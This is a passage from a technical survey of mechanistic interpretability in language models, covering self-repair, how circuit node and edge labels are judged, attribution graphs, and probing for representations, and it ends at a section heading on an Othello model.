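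Compensation of this kind is common. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knock out one attention layer during factual recall, another increases its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it on ordinary text, in several families of models. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, and defined

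self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text reduces that effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the self-repair was larger than the lost direct effect, and the model did better without the head.

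Some self-repair happens without any other component taking over the removed head's role. Removing a head's output often shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then offsets part of the effect, as it did in the pruned circuits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

Two of the negative name movers also contribute to the self-repair that follows the removal of the name movers, accounting for 39% of it according to *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). Removing the name movers weakens the prediction that the negative name movers suppress, so they suppress it less.

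A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a node has no role. Measuring the direct effect as well shows whether the node was contributing something that the rest of the network made up for.

### The same heads on other prompts

If the labels for the indirect object circuit are right, repeating both names should make the model choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions Mary again, for example to say that her day went well. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

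The labels got the direction right, but the model still chose correctly about three times in four, and simply discarding every repeated name can't explain that. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on similar prompts. The circuit's logit difference was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full model. When the prompts mentioned "Mary" three times, the gap widened, with 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the full model.

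The circuit did better because researchers isolate it by ablating everything outside it, which cuts the routes from every word except the second "John" into the heads that detect repeats. The circuit can then detect only that "John" is repeated, which happens to be what it needs. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". "Inhibits the subject" fits this head on the original sentences, where only the subject is repeated, but "inhibits repeated names" is more accurate on a wider range of inputs.

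Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. They found the same heads, with extra edges from the added words. So the nodes stayed the same even where their original labels were too narrow.

The explanation of the negative name movers needed a bigger correction. Wang and colleagues had guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident about names. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general job, which they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". Copy suppression is useful on ordinary text, but on Wang and colleagues' task it lowers the logit of the correct name.

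They also measured how much of the head this label covers. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the damage with the damage from averaging out the head's whole direct effect on the output:

effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole direct effect averaged out)

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the normal model's predictions. A perfect description would score 1, and copy suppression scored 0.769. Few labels come with a score like this, but the copy suppression label still leaves about a quarter of the head's direct effect unexplained and doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

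### General roles

A label that fits several tasks is more useful than one that fits a single dataset, though it usually has to be more abstract. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect object task with one about colours in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. A typical colour prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads. The heads that copy names also copy colours, so "name mover" is too narrow a label for them.

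The inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. Replacing their activations slightly improved the score. Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit work as it does for names, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The heads that copy the answer responded as the account of the name task predicts. This is good evidence that the inhibition heads have the same causal role in both tasks, even though they normally don't help on the colour task.

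Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S3martCirc*, reduce the vocabulary to two roles. A "functional" node transforms its input, and a "passthrough" node mostly passes it on. To assign the roles without human judgement, they calculate

FI = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖

Sim(X) records how similar the node's inputs are at each pair of token positions, and Sim(Y) does the same for its outputs. A high value is meant to indicate a transformation.

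These roles apply to any task because they leave out what the information is about. Labeling a head "passthrough" doesn't convey that it carries the position of a repeated name. The measure is also debatable, since moving information from one position to another can change which positions look alike. Zheng and colleagues class name movers as functional, although Wang and colleagues describe them as copying. The two roles may help find important nodes, but they include too little detail to interpret them.

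### Labels written by language models

Nobody can study tens of thousands of learned features the way researchers studied 26 heads, so a language model usually gives each feature an activation-based label, using the passages that activate it most. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add two ways to get effect-based labels. They give the labelling model either the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes and suppresses, or the tokens whose logits change most when they amplify the feature.

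One method scores a label separately on inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the first five. For the output test, researchers amplify the feature while the model being studied generates text, then do the same with two random features. They ask a language model which of the three sets of text fits the label, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

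Activation-based labels usually scored higher on inputs, and effect-based labels usually scored higher on outputs. Labels that combined both kinds of information generally scored best, but their output score was only about 66% for residual-stream features and 45–50% for MLP features. *FADE* (2025) also scores descriptions on both inputs and outputs.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the activation-based and effect-based labels for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For another 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 23%, the effect-based label was a broader version of the activation-based one.

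A label can score well despite several problems. The input test uses sentences derived from the label, so it doesn't check for activity that the label leaves out. If a feature is active on both cats and trains, the label "cats" would still pass, because the feature is more active on sentences about cats than on neutral ones. A label can also cover inputs that don't activate the feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) says that a feature for a general concept can stay inactive on a special case that has its own feature, because activating both would increase the sparsity penalty. For example, a "dog" feature might not activate on terriers if they have their own feature.

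The collection of texts matters too. Some features look dead because nothing in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts based on what such features promote, and activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLPs.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that features from randomly initialised models get similar automatic scores to features from trained ones. A high score can therefore show that a label matches a pattern of activity, but not that the model learned or uses that pattern. When researchers group features by label to trace a prompt through the network, mistakes in the labels carry over into the trace.

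### When the effect changes with the context

Effect-based labels usually assume that a feature pushes the output in roughly the same direction each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They removed one feature at a time in many contexts, recorded the change Δ in all the logits, and calculated

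consistency = average cosine similarity of Δ over all pairs of contexts

A value of 1, which few features had, means that removing the feature always shifts the logits in the same direction, though perhaps by different amounts.

"Value-like" features carry fixed information, such as a city's country, and "pointer-like" features support an operation, such as finding an earlier pattern and copying the word that followed it. The effects of value-like features were more often organised, though usually along several directions, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

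Features with scattered effects can still matter a great deal. In a task where the prompt assigns made-up labels to random words, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A label for such features should describe the operation, such as "copies the word that came next last time", rather than list the words they promote, because the operation stays the same while the promoted words change with the prompt.

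Hoang and colleagues chose pointer-like features for being active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the answer was. Features chosen that way are unlikely to promote the same word every time, which complicates the comparison between the groups. The result shows that important features can lack a fixed direction, but it is weaker evidence of how common the two types are.

### Features that depend on the training run and the wording

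A head is already part of the network being explained, whereas a learned feature comes from a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, and training that second network again can give a different set of features. Ladner and Althoff cite Paulo and Belrose for the finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Apparently, many sets of directions can meet the training objective about equally well.

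The features a search finds also depend on the type of autoencoder. Hoang and colleagues used one search method to find the features that carry a city's country at a single layer of Gemma 2. It selected 12,900 features from one type of autoencoder, 2,828 from another and 3,654 from a third, although all three had the same total number of features. It would therefore be misleading to speak of "the" country features of this model, and any label for a learned feature has to include the name of its autoencoder.

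Even with one autoencoder, rewording a sentence can change which features are active. Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word before a chosen target word with a synonym, and compared the 20 most active features at the target before and after. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the two sets. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the overlap fell to 0.27 in the worst layer, so only about 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed the same. When they reworded whole sentences, it fell to 0.05.

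These figures describe a worst case. Ladner and Althoff recorded the range of each activation across the reworded sentences, then searched within those ranges for the combination that changed the features most. There may be no actual sentence that produces that combination. They also deliberately chose target words with many meanings. Of the autoencoders they tested with a single synonym, GPT-2's was the most fragile. The worst-layer overlap was 0.62 for Gemma 2's autoencoder and 0.70 for a GPT-2 transcoder.

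Some of the change in the features may also be correct. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed on 21% of the single-synonym swaps, so the model was sometimes computing something different, and a faithful set of features should then change too. A fairer test would use only swaps that don't change the model's prediction.

### Four standards for a label

These cases support asking four things of a label:

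- Specificity: it should say when the node is inactive as well as when it is active, and fit that node better than comparable ones.
- Coverage: it should come with a stated range of inputs and an estimate of how much of the node's activity or effect it accounts for over that range.
- A tested effect: changing the node should change later computation in the way the label predicts, after allowing for self-repair.
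- Stability: it should survive rewording that leaves the model's behaviour the same and, for learned features, retraining of the autoencoder.

The label "name mover" is specific and has a tested effect, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how much of these heads' activity on ordinary text it covers. The copy-suppression label for head 10.7 does better on coverage, but it can't simply be transferred to other models. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found a negative head that attends only to the repeated name and lowers its logit, which helps the model get the answer right. Most automatic feature labels have passed only an activation test, so they are best treated as guesses about what the features do.

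## What it takes to say what an edge means

Even when two nodes are labeled well, it may be unclear what information passes between them. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the labels "duplicate-token" and "S-inhibition" would fit whether the edge between these heads carried the repeated name or, as Wang and colleagues found, mostly the name's position. Ablating the edge shows how much the score depends on it, but not whether it carries the name or the position.

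An interpretation of an edge has to describe what the first node sends and what the second node does with it. It also has to specify which inputs it covers, because the same connection can carry different things on different prompts.

### Weights, effects and attributions

Researchers use "edge" for three different quantities. Suppose node A feeds node B through a weight of 2, and A's activation is 3 on a clean prompt and 1 on a corrupted one.

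- If an edge is a nonzero weight, its strength is 2 on every prompt.
- If it is a linear attribution, its strength is the activation times the weight, 3 × 2 = 6. This is how much A contributes to B's input on the clean prompt.
- If it is a measured causal effect, a researcher replaces the 3 with a 1, which lowers B's input by 4, and records how far the model's score moves. The score might fall by 1.5, or stay the same if later components compensate.

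These numbers don't show what A's activation stands for or how B transforms the input it gets from A. B might add that input to others, for example, or stay inactive until the total passes a threshold.

The effect of an edge into an attention head depends on where it enters. The head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far, and it attends most to the positions whose keys have a large dot product with the query. It then copies the values from those positions. An edge into the query or key helps determine which positions the head attends to, while an edge into the value affects what the head copies from them.

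### How a small circuit closes a string

The sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues have so few nonzero weights that a person can follow them one at a time. One of their circuits closes strings in Python code. After `print("hello`, the model should predict `")`, and after `print('hello`, it should predict `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and every edge is a nonzero weight.

In the string that opens with a double quote, the token `("` activates a channel of the residual stream that marks double quotes. A separate channel marks single quotes. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One writes to a "quote detector" channel, which is positive for either kind of quote. The other writes to a "quote type" channel, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

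Both values stay at the position of the opening quote until layer 10. In that layer, an attention head at the last position uses the quote detector as its key, so it attends to the opening quote and skips the words in between. It uses the quote type as its value, so it copies a positive number to the last position, and this number favours `")`. If the string had opened with a single quote, the number would be negative and favour `')`.

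| Number of edges | Connection | What passes along it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both quote channels to the detector neuron | Whether there is a quote of either kind |
| 2 | Both quote channels to the type neuron | Which kind of quote it is |
| 2 | Each neuron to its own residual channel | The same information, kept at the opening quote |
| 1 | Detector channel to the head's key | Where the opening quote is |
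| 1 | Type channel to the head's value | Which kind of quote to copy |
| 1 | The head's value to an output channel | The kind of quote, now at the last position |

The model needs both the key edge and the value edge to answer correctly. A researcher who knew only that ablating either one hurts performance couldn't tell which locates the quote and which identifies it.

The head's query has no incoming edge in the circuit because it is nearly constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value across the whole training distribution. The model's loss rose only about 18% as much as it did when they set the query to zero.

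The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The table describes what these components do when the model closes a string, but does not explain their other 32 edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that 41 edges are few enough for someone to trace the circuit without examples of the task. The output channel keeps its meaning on other code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. However, Gao and colleagues chose this channel as an unusually clean example.

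A second circuit shows why the transformation matters. It determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. An attention head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth. A later head tests whether this depth is above a threshold. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give a depth of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give only 0.02.

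Gao and colleagues knew that this edge carries an average, so they predicted that the model would mistake a very long nested list for a flat one. Someone who labelled the edge "number of open brackets" would miss this problem. Gao and colleagues also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make a flat list look nested. The full model made both mistakes. This circuit would be harder to find without examples of the task, because its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

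### Attribution graphs

An ordinary dense network has far too many weights to follow this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Anthropic, therefore draws the edges in a "replacement model", in which transcoder features stand in for the MLPs. This produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one predicted token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and error terms.

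For each prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in normalisation at the values these took in the original model. After that, everything between one feature's output and a later feature's input is multiplication and addition. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. If a feature has incoming edges of 4, 2 and −1, its input is 5, and it is active if this passes its threshold.

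Multiplying activations by gradients gives only an estimate in edge attribution patching, but here it is exact, at least for the replacement model, because the path contains no nonlinearities. A single backward pass gives the direct effects of all earlier nodes on a chosen feature, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in their paper on *circuit-tracer*, a software library for drawing these graphs.

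In one example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its first letter, and from those features to others that promote "DAG". A reader can follow these steps because Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph and then grouped its features by hand.

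#### Grouping the features

Three features are active on "Digital" in this prompt, and they respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, "D", and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into a "supernode". They also tried to group features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

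The features are often narrower than the steps a researcher wants to describe. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. An arrow into a "say 'during'" supernode would therefore stand for different edges on different prompts. The grouping is part of the interpretation, and someone who grouped the features differently could draw different arrows from the same numbers.

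#### Error nodes

An error node represents the difference between an MLP's real output and the transcoders' reconstruction of it. It has outgoing edges because later features receive this difference too. It has no interpretation and no incoming edges, so any path traced back to an error node ends there.

On one example prompt, about 61% of the input's influence on the output ran entirely through features, and the rest passed through error nodes. Errors were a much bigger problem when a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

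#### Frozen attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head copies but not why the head attends to that position. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally". It omits the more interesting step, in which a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt".

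The same method applied to the string-closing circuit would keep the value edge and lose the key edge. We would see that the quote type reaches the end of the string, but not what makes the head attend to the opening quote.

#### Checking the edges

All these edges belong to the replacement model, so researchers have to test them in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse the activations of a whole supernode and check whether later supernodes change in the expected direction. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 shut down the route that computes the last digit but left the route for the rough size of the answer mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95.

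Across pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. The same change in both models had similar effects one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the effects diverged over further layers.

These tests support the rough shape of the graphs better than the individual edge weights. The supernode experiments test several features together, and Ameisen and colleagues usually choose the range of layers where the intervention has the largest effect. They also freeze the attention patterns during the interventions, so the tests don't show what would happen if the intervention changed those patterns too.

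### From one prompt to many

An attribution edge applies to one prompt, because it depends on the source's activation and on where the attention heads attended on that prompt. If the source is inactive on another prompt, the edge is zero there.

The part of the edge that runs straight through the residual stream does stay the same. It has a fixed "virtual weight", which depends only on the direction the source writes and the direction the target reads. But many virtual weights never matter, so a large one isn't enough to support a general claim about the network. Because millions of features share one residual stream, two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

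To filter these out, they adjust each virtual weight V by how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)]

E is the average over a large sample of text. More of the game feature's strongest connections made sense after this adjustment. But the adjustment can give great importance to pairs with tiny virtual weights just because they are often active together. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always keeps another switched off, they are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the edge may be important.

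Single-prompt graphs have a similar gap because they normally include only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore has to include an edge to a "can't answer" feature, which is inactive on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

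General claims are easier to support in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues looked at all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable. For instance, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" directly promote answers ending in 5. This edge has the same meaning across many sums, but that doesn't show what it does outside arithmetic.

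A measured causal effect also holds only for the prompts, replacement values and score that the researcher used. A nonzero weight is the same for all inputs, but researchers still need to specify the range of inputs their interpretation of it covers, as the 32 unexplained edges of the string-closing components show.

### How edges combine

Two edges into the same node can each look unimportant and still be essential together. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort incoming edges by how they combine. They use three types: AND, where the receiving node needs all its inputs; OR, where any one is enough; and ADDER, where each input adds to the effect. For two inputs, with 0 for ablated and 1 for intact, the receiving node's effect on the output is:

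| Input 1 | Input 2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The table shows why the direction of patching matters. Corrupting one input of a clean run (the bottom row) has no effect for OR, and restoring one input of a corrupted run (the top row) has no effect for AND. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They label an edge AND if only the corrupting search finds it, OR if only the restoring search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

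They tested these labels on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but that test isn't very independent, since an edge gets the OR label partly because the corrupting search didn't find it.

The labels can also be wrong if one search keeps more edges than the other, because some ADDER edges will then appear in only one list. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by making the two circuits about the same size. A node that mixes the types is a harder case, such as one that works if inputs 1 and 2 are both present or if input 3 is present. Removing any single input from the clean run changes nothing, and restoring a single input in the corrupted run helps only if it is input 3. Testing one edge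 at a time would therefore miss inputs 1 and 2, whether the test removes or restores them.

Chen and colleagues report that OR edges typically come from backup routes for the same function, while AND edges often connect different functions that the model needs together. This helps with interpretation, but we can't tell from the label "AND" what either edge carries.

### Missed causes and broken chains

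OR edges illustrate a general problem with counterfactual tests, which check whether the outcome would change without a proposed cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) takes two such problems from the philosophy of causation.

One is overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same time. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so the test implies that neither rock was a cause. In a network, either of two neurons might be enough to push a later node to the level where more input hardly changes its output, so ablating just one of them has almost no effect.

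Backup heads, which take over when the main heads are missing, are a related case that philosophers call preemption. Mueller wrote in 2024 that preemption had been found in language models, but that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, where several components are active at once and each is enough to produce the effect, in a large one. Components with the same effect usually add to each other, so each still makes a measurable difference. The OR edges in GPT-2 small don't settle whether simultaneous overdetermination occurs, because they could come from backups that are active only when something else is missing.

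Mueller's other problem concerns chains of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but it would be odd to say that she survived because of the boulder, since she would have been fine if it had never moved.

The same thing can happen along a path in a circuit. Suppose ablating node A lowers node B from 5 to 4, and the output depends on B only through whether B is above 3. Ablating A changes B, and ablating B changes the output, but ablating A doesn't change the output. Ablating A can also have no effect on the output because A has a second route to it that cancels the effect through B.

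A path of arrows from A to the output therefore doesn't show that A affects the output. Mueller recommends reading each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it joins, unless everything from A has to pass through B and A can fully control B. He thinks neurons, heads and features will rarely meet both conditions.

Cancellation also matters for attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues measure indirect influence by dropping either the minus signs or the negative edges, then multiplying the edge strengths along each path and adding up the products. Two routes that cancel in the model can therefore still produce a high influence score.

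Keeping only the nodes that affect the final output can remove the steps that explain how an important node works. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. A published circuit for how it continues numbered lists included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item, but no edges leading into that feature. When Mueller searched for what affects this feature, instead of what affects the output, he found a chain of earlier features. Those in the first layer detect particular numbers, later ones detect sequences of numbers in any order, and others then detect increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbered citations, which were common in the dataset and may have little to do with counting. Keeping the edges that affect intermediate nodes makes an explanation more complete but can also add irrelevant features.

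### Interpreting single weights

An interpretation of one weight should ideally hold across all of the model's inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when single MLP weights matter. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places as a Python function. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

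They then remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They calculate the "inverse" in the same way, but keep the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. Suppose the normal loss is 2.340 and removing the weight raises it to 2.350. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.342, the recovery is 0.8. If keeping it only elsewhere gives a loss of 2.349, the inverse is 0.1. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it applies to no more than half of the text.

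On new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models reliably passed, compared with 9.6% for a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% for a dense model trained on the same stories, and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, but the four models ranked in the same order with every rule-writing model they tried.

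The rules can show differences that a node label leaves out. One neuron in the code model is active mainly on numbers, so "detects digits" would be a natural label. Its nine nonzero input weights have different rules. For instance, some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that these rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. A rule for the key edge in the string-closing circuit might correctly predict where the edge matters without showing that it helps determine where a head attends. The rules also mostly cover the current word and its neighbours, so a weight whose role is clear but depends on meaning or distant text would fail the test.

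### Splitting up the weight matrices

Since single weights in dense models mostly fail this test, researchers are also looking for better units inside the weight matrices. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix W as a product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a limited set of input coordinates, computes one number, and writes it to a limited set of output coordinates. The dense block of edges becomes a list of units whose connections a researcher can count and ablate.

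Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and compared methods whose replacements predicted text about equally well. Their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits of transcoder features on all four tasks, including the indirect object task and Greater-Than. Two exact factorisations with dense factors needed more connections, which suggests that having zeros in the factors matters, not just splitting the matrix.

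There is less evidence about what the units mean. Yan and colleagues labelled six highly ranked units in a Greater-Than circuit based on the contexts where they were most active. Four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two concerned syntax or named entities. Because these labels come from activations and cover only a few units, they don't establish what the units' edges carry.

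Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition is an alternative way to split up the weights. Yan and colleagues look for pieces with few connections, whereas parameter decomposition looks for pieces that the network needs only on some inputs. Each of these pieces reads along one direction in activation space and writes along another. A researcher can interpret and ablate the pieces as units in their own right, instead of treating the weights only as edges between neurons.

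Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim prefer raw weights where possible, because a learned decomposition may reflect its own training objective as well as the network's computation. The worry is reasonable, but their results for dense models are a good reason to try decomposition on those models. When Yan and colleagues tested Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition method on a single matrix, it didn't reproduce the original model closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits. A modified version did, but its circuits needed more connections than those from Yan and colleagues' own method. Counting connections favours their method, since parameter decomposition doesn't try to limit how many coordinates a piece reads or writes.

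## When an intermediate state stands for something

What passes along an edge is a pattern of activations, and to describe it researchers usually have to say what the pattern stands for. In the indirect object circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues read certain activations as the position of the repeated name. A claim like this can mean three different things:

- The property is decodable, so someone who has the activations can work it out from them.
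- Later parts of the network use this information to produce the output.
- The pattern represents the property, which means that it stands for the property and could be wrong about it.

Decodability is by far the easiest to establish. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can carry a lot of information about a variable without any of its states functioning as a representation of it. Machine learning researchers often call every intermediate activation a "representation", which makes the third claim, that the state represents something, true by definition and therefore useless as an explanation.

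### Harding's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes stricter conditions for representation. A pattern of activations represents a property on a given task if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to do the task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and designs a test for each.

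#### Information

The amount of information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences have a singular subject and the rest a plural one, the uncertainty about which kind a sentence has is 1 bit. If the activations always allow a guess that is 90% reliable, about 0.47 bits remain, so the activations carry about 0.53 bits of information about whether the subject is singular.

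To measure this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from h. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so if its expected loss is 0.6 bits, the activations carry at least 0.4 bits of information about Z.

It can be hard to tell which property the information in an intermediate state is about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA model. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently found a property that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

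Yetman replies that the activations still carry information about truth, if only indirectly. They do by the definition above, but that doesn't justify the label "truth", because anyone who relied on that label would expect the probe to handle the word "not".

#### Use

To test whether a network uses some information, a researcher edits the activations to remove it and checks whether the output gets worse. In one of Harding's examples, BERT, a model that fills in missing words, is given "The man with the children … at us" and correctly rates "waves" above "wave". After the researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, BERT rates the two verbs about equally. This suggests that BERT was using that information, but the same activations may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, including which noun is the subject, and the edit could have changed the ratings by scrambling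 that structure.

Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions after the edit, and that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the edit instead changes the output to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the model's score may drop, but its output still reflects that the subject is singular.

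Nobody can check every other property, or every way in which later layers might read the activations, so evidence that the network uses a property comes in degrees. One common method trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, and repeats this until no linear probe can recover the property. In the paper that introduced this method, a nonlinear probe could still recover it. If later layers also read the property nonlinearly, the deletion would miss information that the network uses.

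#### Misrepresentation

In *What does it mean to represent?* (2022), Harding wants to explain a network's mistakes as misrepresentations, just as we might explain why someone jumps at a piece of rope by saying that they misrepresented it as a snake. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. She edits the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the result supports her explanation.

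An ordinary interchange intervention is less convincing here. A researcher could copy in activations from another sentence where "waltzes" is a noun, but the model might have misread that sentence too.

Yetman leaves this condition out, arguing that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is good enough for someone who drives only on highways, and a perfect map reliably gets people lost if they align it incorrectly with the compass. Harding also accepts that misrepresentation doesn't always hurt performance, but requires that it be possible. The condition is useful in circuit research because it suggests a further experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a version in which researchers deliberately make the state wrong and check whether the network makes the corresponding mistake.

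### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful enough probe can work out almost anything from them that it could from the text itself. The probe, rather than the network, may then be doing the computation. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where a clever friend's ability to follow the clues doesn't mean you can follow them. Researchers therefore prefer small linear probes. They can also give every word a random label and check whether the probe learns those labels. If it does, it can memorise, so its success on the real property is weaker evidence about the network.

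Even a simple probe shows only that the property can be decoded. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they were trained on. Elazar and colleagues found the same year that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how important the property is for the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

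Networks carry information they don't use, partly because the residual stream passes everything along unless some component removes it. A property can also be decodable because it correlates with another one that the network does use.

### The board in an Othello model

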